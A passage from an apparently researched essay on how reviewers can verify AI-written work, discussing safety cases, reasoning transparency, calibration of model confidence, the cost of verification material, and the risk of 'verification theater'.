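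According to Haddon-Cave, military safety cases were generally too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that the equipment was safe rather than to find reasons it might not be. Argument diagrams could be yards long, and their complexity gave false comfort. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but wants them to be short, proportionate to the risk, and written with the people who operate the equipment. The inquiry also recommended renaming them "risk cases" to encourage authors to look for dangers.

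Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found little empirical evidence about whether safety cases work better than other ways of spending the same money. Many engineers value safety cases, and a controlled comparison on real aircraft or reactors would be very hard to run. Even so, decades of use are not good evidence that a similar structure will help people review AI-written work.

Open Philanthropy, a charitable grantmaker, developed a less formal approach for written reports. In the 2017 guide *Reasoning Transparency*, Muehlhauser advises writers to open with a summary that links to the detailed arguments, to indicate which considerations matter most, and to say how confident they are in each major claim and why. The support for a claim might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick look at one, or only an impression from conversations. Phrases such as "Supposedly (I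 haven't checked)" are rare in scientific papers, but reviewers can use them to find claims that still need checking.

This advice covers claims that no tool can test, which Eigner and colleagues' framework leaves largely to people. But it depends on authors knowing how confident they should be, and an AI system may not know. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey in which language models' 99% confidence ranges contained the right answer only 65% of the time. The models in that survey are old, but a reviewer should still want evidence that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Without that evidence, "I read only the abstract", if a record of the AI's work confirms it, is more useful than "90% confident".

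### The cost of the extra material

All of this material takes effort to produce and to read. Bishop and Bloomfield report that the software protecting Canada's Darlington nuclear reactor took about 50 person-years to assess, probably more than it took to develop. Muehlhauser describes a charity review by GiveWell that has 125 endnotes and gives a source or explanation for nearly every substantive claim, and he considers that level of detail too much work for most analysts.

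Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the number of reviewers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) proposes publishing each paper with a "blueprint" that maps its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions. The author records this structure once so that each reader doesn't have to reconstruct it. If a blueprint takes six hours to prepare and saves each reader half an hour, it takes 12 readers to recover the preparation time, so it would suit a widely used paper but not a memo for one manager. An AI could prepare the blueprint in minutes, but somebody would then have to check that too.

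Reviewers can also save effort by reusing completed checks. Liu and colleagues propose storing a claim with its evidence, its limits and the name of the person who checked it. In their example, an engineer confirms a warning about how a program connects to a database, and a colleague later adds an exception. They answer the objection that human checking would slow everything down by arguing that minor claims can stay labelled as unchecked and that 99 other developers can rely on one engineer's work. Those 99 would also inherit any mistake the engineer made, and a "validated" label could discourage them from looking for it. The recorded limits and later corrections reduce this danger only if people read them.

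For a single reviewer, the extra material has to save more time than it takes to read, or help catch errors the reviewer would otherwise miss. A fifty-page audit of a fifty-page report could easily do neither. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) therefore recommends giving peer reviewers a compact map of what the conclusions depend on and which checks remain undone. Listing the undone checks is especially useful because a reviewer can't infer them from the successful ones.

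Supplying this material can also become a ritual, which You et al. call "verification theater." They cite an experiment at the 2024 NeurIPS conference in which authors could satisfy an AI checklist assistant by inventing justifications. They prefer evidence from running a test, such as a log that a reviewer can reproduce. A log is harder to fake than a written justification, but the reviewer still has to ask whether the test was the right one.
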